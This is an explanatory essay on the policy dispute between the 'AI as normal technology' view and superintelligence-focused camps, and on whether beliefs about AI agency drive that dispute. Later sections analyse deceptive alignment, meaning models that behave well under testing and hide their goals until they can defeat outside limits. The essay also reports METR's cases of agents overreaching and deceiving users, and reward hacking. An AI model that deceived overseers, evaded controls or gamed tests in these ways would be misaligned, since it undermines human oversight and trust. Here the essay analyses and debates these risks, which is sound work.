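# AI agency and the policy split between "normal technology" and superintelligence views

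## The two camps and what they ask governments to do

People who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what governments should do, and since 2025 much of the argument has been between two views. One is that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society much as electricity and the internet did. The other is that AI is heading towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People with the first view mostly want governments to prepare society for harm and help useful AI spread. Many who expect superintelligence want tight limits on who can build the most powerful systems, or a complete stop to their development.

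The normal-technology camp is a fairly compact group around two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The superintelligence camp is a looser group of advocates who base their policies on the same expectation about where AI is going but recommend quite different things.

### Two documents from April 2025

Two documents published eleven days apart gave the dispute its present shape. On April 14, 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. They predict that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive, because a new capability changes little until companies build products on it and organisations rearrange their work around those products. They expect people to stay in charge throughout, and a growing share of human jobs to consist of supervising AI.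 They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but still expect the effects to be slow.

The other document, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about an invented company called OpenBrain that uses its own AI to speed up AI research. By early 2026 OpenBrain is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI, and by January 2027 three times as fast. Over the rest of that year its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, which a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, summarizes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower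 or faster. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, with their median estimates somewhat later.

The two teams also disagree about which predictions are worth making. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the AI 2027 team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027. Their answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) is "pretty much like the world in 2025". When asked about 2035 or 2045, they decline to write a scenario because they think those years could still turn out very differently depending on what people and institutions do.

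### The terms of the argument

Four of the terms describe how AI can go wrong and how to prevent it. Misuse is harm by people who use AI for their own ends, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write convincing emails. Misalignment is an AI acting against the intent of its developer or user when no human means any harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Alignment is the work of making an AI's own aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Control means limits on what an AI can do that are meant to hold even if alignment has failed. A bank relies on something like alignment when it hires honest cashiers and on control when it counts the tills every evening. Controls for AI include audits, live monitoring, automatic shut-offs and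 a rule that each system gets access only to what its task requires.

Two more terms describe pace, and people often confuse them. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which takes about a year in *AI 2027*. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into the everyday work of people and organisations, and it can lag far behind the technology itself. Someone could consistently expect a fast takeoff and slow diffusion, or the reverse.

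Resilience is society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They include licences to build or distribute it, export controls on the chips that run it, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A halt is an enforced stop to the development of superintelligence, usually by international agreement, and a pause is a halt with an end date.

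The two camps disagree about whether "superintelligence" is a coherent idea. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is incoherent as people usually conceive it, because they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI's help. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, treats this as quibbling. It argues that the question of whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein may have no answer, but that Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

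### What the normal-technology authors want

Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience at the centre of policy, mostly through fairly ordinary government measures. They want funding for research on AI risks, disclosure rules for developers of high-stakes systems, protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems, more technical expertise in the civil service, and support for institutions such as the free press that AI may weaken. They think these are worth doing whichever view of AI proves right. They admit that other measures are riskier. Open-weight releases, more competition and several regulators instead of one would help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would adopt these cautiously and be ready to change course.

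"AI as Normal Technology" also treats better evidence as a policy goal. It says researchers know strikingly little about how attackers actually use AI, and that governments could fund research to find out. It also warns that AI's benefits may not arrive, and recommends that governments train workers, open up public data, improve the electricity grid and clear up legal doubts, as the United States did in 2000 when it made electronic signatures valid. To spread the gains, it suggests strengthening safety nets and taxing AI companies, perhaps to fund journalism and the arts.

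They reject nonproliferation because they think governments cannot enforce it and that it creates single points of failure. They have kept this position, with some qualifications. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight Institute published in May 2026, they describe American export controls on chips as "a modest intervention" about which reasonable people can disagree. They also see some value in voluntary testing before release, since it could give defenders time to prepare. They object more strongly to licensing regimes that would let a government decide which models a company may release, and to restrictions on open-weight models.

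Narayanan now sounds closer to the other camp on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. In a comment on Anthropic's figures about automating its own work, Narayanan called a fully closed loop, with no human contribution left in it, arguably a more important and more tractable target for regulation than superintelligence or thresholds of computing power. Such a rule would govern what happens inside a laboratory, which is slightly at odds with the 2025 essay's view that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it.

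### What the superintelligence-focused advocates want

The *AI 2027* team began as forecasters and said their scenario was not a recommendation. Their policy views at the time leaned towards alignment, because they thought control would be useful in the early stages but would fail against anything much cleverer than people. In July 2026 they published a recommendation, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) described its aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing more transparency from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries. In *AI 2040*'s scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

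Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote some of Plan A, explains how the plan would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten where he speaks only for himself. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They would also trace existing chips and move them into data centres that both countries' inspectors can audit. The team thinks they could find 98.5% of these chips. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models there, under a capability cap that the two governments raise together, and everyone in the world could use the results. In the mid-2030s the governments would hold the cap at about the level of the top human geniuses. Control measures would keep those systems safe enough to use, and their main task would be to solve alignment. The governments would raise the cap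 again only once they were very confident that AI was aligned, which the team guesses might be around 2040.

Plan A has an end date because its writers expect the treaty to decay. Alexander cites the precedent of nuclear arms control, where New START lapsed in 2026. A cheating government could also make progress with the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed, and better hardware would eventually let small laboratories train dangerous systems. Some of the team are open to a longer wait. The document sketches an alternative, Plan S, which one of its writers said in the comments on the announcement "might even be better than Plan A".

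The word "slowdown" can mislead, because growth under Plan A could still be much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect without any slowdown. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the economy might still double in size every year under the plan.

Other advocates focused on superintelligence want stricter policies or a different approach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, seeks an international halt. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued for one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, saying that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that would leave humanity alive. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, drew on nuclear strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt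 and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that rival states should deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, and should cooperate to keep dangerous chips and models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

Nonproliferation restricts who may have powerful AI, while a halt restricts how powerful AI may become. The proposals mix the two in different proportions.

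| | Who may build powerful AI | How far it may go | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Many actors, including through open-weight models | No general limit, though Narayanan would regulate closed-loop self-improvement | Resilience, plus control of AI in use |
| AI Futures Project | Existing companies, in data centres that the US and China both audit | A cap that rises by agreement, with superintelligence around 2040 | Control first, then alignment |
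| MIRI | Nobody, where superintelligence is concerned | A halt short of superintelligence | An enforced international agreement |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | States and their companies, with rogue actors shut out | No bid for dominance that rivals would feel forced to sabotage | Deterrence and nonproliferation |

The two programmes overlap in places. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI companies to disclose more, as does the AI Futures Project, and members of both teams signed a joint statement in 2025 listing points of agreement. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can compromise on everything else. Limiting control of AI to a few organisations might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market and so worsen the dangers of a normal technology. Making AI freely available would reduce those dangers but might make a superintelligence harder to contain.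 A policy that is sensible under one view may therefore do harm if the other is correct.

### A dispute about agency, or about speed?

Why the prescriptions divide is less obvious than the prescriptions themselves, and the two teams give different impressions of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their essay by objecting that hopeful and fearful visions of AI both treat it as "akin to a separate species". They call AI a tool and reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". They describe the entity they object to as "highly autonomous" and "potentially superintelligent", but a system could be either without being the other. The passage therefore does not by itself establish that the camps favor different policies because one side expects AI to have goals and act on them and the other does not.

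In its reply, the AI Futures Project says the public sees Narayanan and Kapoor as expecting slow AI progress and the Project as expecting fast progress, which it considers "pretty close" to the truth. It says their biggest disagreement is over its own expectation that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. The philosopher Dan Williams also leaves agency out of his account of what the AI safety world believes. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) reduces the "superintelligence perspective" to three claims, that self-improvement, superintelligence and a transformed world are all imminent. None of these is about what AI will want. The AI Futures Project does bring up agency elsewhere in its reply, where it grants that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed "minimally-intelligent and unagentic", but it doesn't say which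 of those two conditions matters more.

The two teams also disagree about what divides them. A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion, and Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the cruxes Alexander identifies are not theirs. They barely discussed self-improvement in their essay because they thought obstacles outside the AI, such as regulation and slow institutions, would limit its power however clever its design became. They also warn against treating their position as a single argument. Their case for slow economic change rests on diffusion, while their case on safety rests mainly on the claim that control without alignment is possible and not especially hard. A person can accept the first case and doubt the second, as the journalist Derek Thompson roughly does. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) treats whether AI is normal as the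 fundamental question. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, Thompson agrees with them about jobs but finds AI's risks abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation.

The policy split has several possible sources. The camps may differ over whether AI will have its own goals, how fast it will improve and spread, or how far it can outperform people who are using it. Apart from these predictions, they may also differ over how much evidence a government needs before it acts and how much power it should have when it does.

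## What "AI agency" means and how to test whether it divides the camps

People who argue about whether AI has agency may have any of five claims in mind:

- AI systems work for long stretches without a person supervising each step. This is autonomy.
- They steer towards an outcome and change their approach when circumstances change. This is goal-directedness.
- They have minds that want things.
- Their goals conflict with those of the people who build or use them.
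- AI as a force decides what happens to society, whatever people choose. The usual name for this is technological determinism.

Most of these can be true separately. An email filter runs unattended all night by applying fixed rules. A chess program works towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, even if a person has to type in every move, and nobody thinks it cares whether it wins. A historian can argue that electricity made the modern factory inevitable without believing that electricity had goals. The exception is conflicting goals, which a system can have only if it pursues goals at all.

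### Which claims each camp accepts

Both camps accept that AI can be autonomous to some degree. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against making a person approve every action an AI takes, because usually either the person approves actions without properly checking them or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer methods such as monitoring, where people step in only when something looks wrong. But they worry about AI carrying out larger and larger tasks from end to end, which they call "an ever-present temptation" that would make AI systems harder to understand and control.

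Kapoor and Narayanan have since seen more autonomy than they expected. In the joint statement of November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they and three members of the *AI 2027* team predicted that AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods" before strong AGI. They defined strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Six months later, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues complained that Google had not released the code or the prompt, which ran to many thousands of lines. They still counted the project as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work alone, or nearly alone, for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks.

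Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool, but they don't rule out that it can be goal-directed. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay includes the example of a boat-racing program that learned to circle one area forever, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. The program was steering towards an outcome its designers didn't intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think that training an AI to maximise a single score over a long period makes this kind of failure more likely. They also think such an AI would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, where situations are much more open-ended than in a game.

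The AI Futures Project is less certain about goal-directedness than one might expect. In its reply, the Project compares forecasting an AI catastrophe to forecasting a nuclear war, and argues that a fact nobody yet knows could be decisive in both cases. Its examples are whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon and, for AI, "will future AIs behave like agents?" The Project raises this second question only in passing, in an argument about probability, but its inclusion shows that the Project considers the question open and thinks the answer could greatly change the risk.

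Public discussion often starts with whether AI has a mind. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, opens with the question of whether AI is an "alien mind" or something more normal. The blog post *On different worldviews*, which leans towards the normal-technology side, suggests that the *AI 2027* side treats AI as human when it suits them, because their AIs scheme and deceive as people do but have alien values. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a humanlike intelligence, which they consider inaccurate today and unhelpful for understanding AI's effects on society. They say in a note that whether an individual user might benefit from thinking of a particular system as an intern or a tutor is a separate question.

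Neither camp's policy seems to depend on whether an AI experiences wanting anything. The AI Futures Project writes about "beings as capable as the brightest humans", but the danger it describes comes from what those beings could do, such as working many times faster than people and existing in as many copies as anyone wants. A program could behave well during tests and badly afterwards without any experience of wanting something, and the people it harmed would be no better off.

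Narayanan and Kapoor accept more about conflicting goals than the word "tool" suggests. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. Many who expect superintelligence fear deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". In the joint statement in Asterisk, they went further and agreed that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests don't detect, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned.

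Evidence of AI acting against its users has built up since then. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against the user's intention. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five of the cases involved some of both. A list of incidents can't show how common this behaviour is, because it leaves out all the times an agent did as it was told. Nor does it show that any of these systems had a lasting aim opposed to people's, because an agent can cheat on one job without having any aim beyond finishing it. The cases are still strong evidence that AI sometimes works against its users, which *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't deny. It expresses doubt that misalignment will lead to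 catastrophe, which it calls by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses, meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero.

*AI as Normal Technology* explicitly rejects technological determinism. When it denies that AI is an agent "in determining its future", it is objecting to the idea that the technology determines its own course and people merely adjust. The same objection could be made to a technology with no goals at all. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) makes this clearer, because its argument doesn't depend on what goals an AI system has. It criticizes Silicon Valley for assuming that AI has a deep internal logic that favors automating human work, and argues that researchers could develop AI in other directions, including ones that make workers more capable.

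Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, define technological determinism as the view that superintelligence will transform society unilaterally, obliterating any bottlenecks. They say that many AI chief executives hold this view and that, surprisingly, some of the industry's strongest critics do too, because these critics rely mainly on slowing AI progress to keep society safe.

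I think that is only partly fair to the critics. People who campaign for a treaty against superintelligence must believe that governments can choose whether anyone builds it, and *AI 2027* has two endings because its writers think human decisions matter. Many of these critics do hold the narrower belief that people will have little say once a superintelligence exists. The AI Futures Project argues, for example, that AI companies could use superintelligence to get past other bottlenecks, perhaps by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That is a claim about how much a superintelligence could do, so a good deal of the argument over determinism is about capability.

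### How to find the beliefs that matter

The idea of a crux suggests a way to test which of these beliefs affect policy. We can replace one belief in a person's case for a policy with what the other side believes, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the case still supports that policy. We should also run the test in the other direction, because a belief can be a crux for only one side.

Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a town needs a sea wall. Both expect big storms, but one thinks the water will rise by four metres and the other thinks half a metre. The argument for the wall depends on there being storms, but a better weather forecast would not settle the disagreement, because it comes from their different estimates of how high the water will rise.

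AI's goals might play the same role in the case for a halt as the storms do in the case for the wall. If so, a campaigner could be right that the case depends on AI having goals, but this still wouldn't explain why the normal-technology authors reject a halt. People can also disagree about something, such as whether machines have minds, without the disagreement affecting what they want governments to do.

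Kapoor and Narayanan's writing provides two rough tests of this kind. In the first, they published their comments on Google's agents a day after an essay in which they again argued against nonproliferation. They accepted that AI was becoming more autonomous but did not change their policy position. The second is Narayanan's case for regulating closed-loop self-improvement. He argues that people can stay in control of AI research if someone oversees the process at enough points. A closed loop would remove those points, which is where the "balance of agency can break". He wants to protect people's agency, which they could lose even if no AI had the goal of taking it. This is one author's view on one kind of regulation, well short of a halt, but here a change in the facts would change the policy he recommends, regardless of AI's goals.

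The AI Futures Project's concession about control of weak, unagentic AI is less helpful here because it changes beliefs about both capability and agency at once. It would be more useful to know what the Project would recommend for a highly capable AI with no goals, or for a mediocre one with bad goals.

### An example with invented numbers

Some arithmetic shows how a belief can be essential to an argument without being what people disagree about. All the numbers in this example are invented. Forecasters have given real probabilities for similar questions, but these are chosen to keep the sums easy. Suppose that

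Risk = g × c × r

where g is the chance that advanced AI has goals that conflict with ours, c is the chance that such an AI can overpower people who have defences in place, and r is the chance that correction comes too late. An advocate of a halt puts each of these at 0.8, which makes the risk 51%. A sceptic puts g at 0.4, c at 0.02 and r at 0.1, which makes it 0.08%. Both of them would favor a halt if the risk were above 5%.

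| Beliefs exchanged | Advocate's risk | Sceptic's risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 0.08% |
| g | 26% | 0.16% |
| c | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| r | 6.4% | 0.64% |
| g and c | 0.64% | 6.4% |
| c and r | 0.16% | 26% |

Swapping the two sides' values of g changes neither verdict. Even if the sceptic became certain that AI would have conflicting goals, the sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise only to 0.2%. If the advocate adopted the sceptic's c, the risk would no longer justify a halt. Adopting the advocate's c would not change the sceptic's verdict, because the risk would rise only to 3.2%, which is still below the threshold. Adopting the advocate's r as well would raise it to 26%.

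The advocate's argument still depends on g being above zero, because if g is zero the risk is zero, however powerful the AI and however slow the correction. In this example, goals are necessary to the case for a halt, but the two people disagree about the halt for reasons other than goals.

The advocate's risk is 640 times the sceptic's because their values differ by a ratio of 2 for g, 40 for c and 8 for r, and these ratios multiply to 640. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each factor's share of the gap is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of 640. That gives about 11% for g, 57% for c and 32% for r.

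A factor's share of the gap doesn't quite show whether accepting the other side's value for it would change someone's verdict. The r factor accounts for almost a third of the gap, but exchanging it alone changes neither person's verdict. The g factor can change a verdict when combined with another factor. A sceptic who had already accepted the advocate's c would put the risk at 3.2%, and accepting the advocate's g as well would raise it to 6.4%, enough to change the sceptic's verdict.

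The result also depends heavily on the sceptic's g of 0.4. If the sceptic had put it at 0.01, giving that value to the advocate would cut the advocate's risk to 0.64%, and goals would be a crux after all. The advocate's verdict changes when g falls just below 0.08. To tell whether goals divide the real camps, we would want to know roughly how likely the normal-technology authors think conflicting goals are, but they have deliberately not given probabilities.

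Their agreement that AI will go on being misaligned suggests a fairly high value for g, but it is weak evidence. The misalignment they describe in the Asterisk statement includes mundane failures, such as an AI that gets distracted while booking a flight and then lies about having finished. In the formula, g refers to goals that would seriously set an AI against people. Someone could think the mundane kind of misalignment almost certain and the serious kind very unlikely. Their description of catastrophic misalignment as speculative doesn't help either, because it applies to the whole risk and could reflect a low value for any of the three factors.

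Narayanan and Kapoor have written more about what corresponds to c. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a chain from more capable AI to more powerful AI to loss of control. They think people who expect superintelligence are pessimistic about breaking the first link, and so try to make very powerful AI safe through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would break the first link by keeping capable AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Narayanan explained on the podcast Hard Fork that power depends on both the AI and the environment in which people deploy it, and that people control the environment (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025). If this works at all, it should offer some protection whether or not the AI is hostile.

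The camps also differ over r. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to catch bad behaviour while an AI is doing unimportant work, long before anyone trusts it with important decisions. The AI Futures Project wants to be ready for a world in which "we get exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all". Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their arguments show at most that the superintelligence perspective is wrong about speed and scale. This fits the idea that c and r matter more than g, although Williams is assessing forecasts, not policies. Goals may be missing from his account because neither side disputes them, or because he was writing about something else.

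The shared 5% threshold is another simplification. It stands for how much people would lose from a halt and how much power they are willing to give governments to enforce one. If the advocate's threshold were 1% and the sceptic's 50%, they could agree that the risk was 10% and still want opposite policies.

### Can people exchange one belief at a time?

One objection to the test is that the three factors may not be independent. Multiplying them is valid if c means the chance given conflicting goals, and r the chance given conflicting goals and an AI able to win. But a sceptic who became convinced that AI would have hostile goals would probably reconsider the other two numbers as well. A hostile AI might hide what it can do, which would delay correction, and it might search for weaknesses in people's defences that an indifferent system would never look for. Suppose (again with invented numbers)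 that raising g to 0.8 led the sceptic to raise c to 0.15 and r to 0.5. The risk would then be 6%, and the sceptic would favor a halt.

Goals can also depend on capability, since many advocates of a halt argue that very capable AI will tend to have goals. Recursive self-improvement could raise both c and r, by making AI more powerful and leaving less time to correct it. In a note to their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole normal-technology thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

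This makes the logarithmic shares hard to take literally. A weaker version of the test still works, in which the person changes one belief, adjusts whatever follows from it, and then reconsiders the policy. An outsider can't easily do this for someone else, so people's own statements about what would change their minds are better evidence than anyone's guess at their probabilities.

*AI as Normal Technology*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, raises a more sweeping objection. It treats each camp's position as a worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, methods, predictions and possibly values reinforce one another and form "a tight bundle". The guide to the essay warns that mixing parts of *AI 2027* with parts of the normal-technology view risks "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". It adds that if the normal-technology view is wrong, it is more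 likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong. If the positions are bundled this way, most rows of the table describe combinations of views that no one could hold, or at least not coherently.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a good example of how hard it is to translate a belief from one worldview into another. They had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that evolution had put no particular pressure on people to be excellent forecasters, so there was little reason to think they had reached the limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor had meant people with training and tools, including AI, and thought biology was irrelevant. After reading the reply several times, they still found it hard to tell where the two sides disagreed. The same confusion could affect estimates of c. A sceptic may picture people defending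 themselves with powerful AI, while an advocate pictures people who have no AI they can trust. Their estimates would then differ partly because they were answering different questions.

Kapoor and Narayanan weaken their bundle objection by letting readers such as Derek Thompson accept their economic argument without their safety argument. In May 2026 they added that their case about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. If readers can separate the economic argument from the safety argument, it is not obvious why they couldn't also separate a belief about AI's goals from a belief about its power.

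The two statements can be reconciled. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic and safety arguments are largely different once a reader has accepted a few basic premises, and they name one: that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. A reader who accepts that premise can judge the two arguments separately, but one who rejects it has reason to doubt both, which is roughly what being wrong wholesale would mean. The premise is about how capable AI can become, so even if the worldviews are bundles, it is not obvious that claims about AI's goals hold them together.

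## Whether treating safety as a matter of deployment assumes AI without goals

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for controlling AI without relying on alignment builds on an earlier argument about misuse. They published *AI safety is not a model property* in their newsletter in March 2024, a year before their Knight Institute essay. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. They objected to the habit of treating safety as a fact about the trained system, like its size.

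### The argument about misuse

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models can write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of a phishing email is usually ordinary. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a company could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

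Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether an output is harmful depends on its context, which the model usually lacks because an attacker can leave it out of the request. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. Against phishing, these are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which engineers have been improving for a couple of decades and which also work on phishing emails that people write.

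The premise about context is hard to dispute, but the one about what information a model has is weaker than it was in 2024. An agent that chooses the victims, writes to them and then uses their stolen passwords has much more information about the scheme than a model that writes one email. Attackers can still divide the work so that no single model has access to all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that giving models more personal information about their users would create new opportunities for data theft.

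The conclusion also depends on the outside defences being good enough. If a model can't recognise misuse, training it to refuse won't be sufficient, but it doesn't follow that email scanners will be.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model itself and sometimes in the surrounding system. O'Keefe thought that deciding which took skill, and that blanket statements excluding either were unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that aligning models wasn't useless, and that models should refuse to produce material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They still differ over where the main effort should go, and the answer could vary from one danger to another.

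Narayanan and Kapoor said their essay was primarily about misuse, including misuse that looks harmless, such as students cheating on homework. They thought the argument also applied to many cases of bias, accidents, adversarial inputs and reward hacking (where an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted), "though less strongly", but they didn't analyze these fully. They put people's overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice outside the essay's scope. They never mentioned AI that pursues goals of its own, either as something the argument covered or as an exception. They used "alignment" to mean training a model to refuse bad requests.

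The 2024 essay is about people's goals and doesn't assume that AI has none. Its premise is that the model lacks context, specifically information about an attacker's plans. That premise no longer helps if the danger comes from the AI's own aims, because the model may have more information than anyone else about what it is going to do. Reaching the same conclusion about misalignment requires a different argument.

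### Extending it to misalignment

In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the primary defence against misalignment "lies downstream", meaning in the places where an AI's actions would do damage. Stronger cybersecurity and better-protected infrastructure would plausibly help against a hostile AI that attacked in the same way as a human. They are less reassuring against an AI that a company has already given passwords and access to its systems.

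Narayanan and Kapoor's broader argument uses a chain in which capability leads to power and power leads to loss of control. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. An accountant may be capable of emptying a company's bank account but lack the power to do so, because every large payment needs a second signature. Narayanan and Kapoor want to put many such obstacles between capability and power. Some come from ordinary engineering, such as making actions reversible and having machines default to a safe state when they fail. Others come from AI safety research, such as having simpler and more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones.

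Narayanan and Kapoor's description of the superintelligence camp as relying on alignment fits some of the camp better than the rest. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would use control for years before relying on alignment. Advocates of a halt would intervene earlier, by stopping capability from rising. Narayanan and Kapoor leave this option out because they assume capability will keep rising.

Nothing in the chain requires AI to lack goals, but Narayanan and Kapoor do make an assumption about its ability. They say control is much more tractable if AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance, especially if it doesn't become superhumanly persuasive. If that assumption is wrong, the accountant may be able to talk the second person into signing.

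"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that companies give AI important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. A system that takes instructions too literally, such as a robot that steals paperclips when told to get some, would fail early and never be trusted with consequential decisions. But this argument assumes that the AI doesn't hide its flaws, as the robot doesn't. An AI that concealed a bad goal might seem reliable until it was given important work.

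### A model that behaves well only when tested

The difficult case is deceptive alignment, in which a model has its own aims and hides them because it understands that people will shut it down if they find out. Such a model might do good work on a company's customer emails and then on its invoices, until the company gives it a job in which it could do serious damage. Its record is excellent, but the company has only seen how the model behaves when misbehaving wouldn't have helped it achieve its aims.

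In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls the situations that the record leaves out "dangerous inputs", meaning contexts in which an AI that went rogue could succeed. However often a company sees a model follow instructions on safe inputs, the good behaviour might not carry over to dangerous ones, and testing this directly could be disastrous.

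The value of a good record depends on how well a disloyal model can pretend. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company thinks there is a 10% chance its new model is only pretending to be loyal. The model then completes 100 minor tasks without a fault, as a loyal model certainly would. If a pretender would give itself away on 2% of tasks, it would have only a 13% chance of getting through all 100, and the company should lower its estimate to about 1.5%. If it would give itself away on 0.1% of tasks, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. If it would never slip, the estimate should stay at 10%, however long the record gets.

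Narayanan and Kapoor discuss deceptive alignment and give reasons for calling deception an engineering problem. Developers already test for it as a standard part of safety evaluation. They can also examine a model's internal workings, which nobody can do to a human suspect, and use AI to help detect deception. In the example, these methods make a pretender more likely to be caught. Whether they help enough depends on how well they detect deception compared with how well the model deceives, and on whether the AI doing the checking is trustworthy.

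If detection fails, the outside limits remain. Unlike a track record, they are supposed to hold regardless of what the model is trying to do.

| Kind of AI | Would minor work expose it? | Would outside limits stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands its instructions | Usually | Yes, if people put them in place |
| Has its own goals and hides them badly | Often | Yes, if people put them in place |
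| Hides its goals well but can't defeat the limits | No | Yes, if people put them in place |
| Hides its goals well and can defeat the limits | No | No |

A skilled pretender therefore defeats the argument from reliability, but it defeats the argument from control only if it can also get past the limits. Goals make the case in the last row of the table dangerous, but the last two rows differ only in the AI's ability.

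The two arguments can also conflict. If people loosen the limits on a system as its record improves, a system that only pretends to be safe could wait to be given access it couldn't take by force. To guard against this, a company would have to consider what each new permission would let the model do if it were hostile, and give its clean record much less weight. Narayanan and Kapoor later agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, which points towards this more cautious approach.

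### Ordinary hackers and intelligence services

The AI Futures Project criticizes the argument from control using a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who says that your adversary in computer security is either Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, or not Mossad. A good password and some caution about strange emails will probably protect you from anyone else, but nothing you do will protect you from Mossad. The Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are offering the equivalent of good passwords against an adversary that will eventually be more like Mossad.

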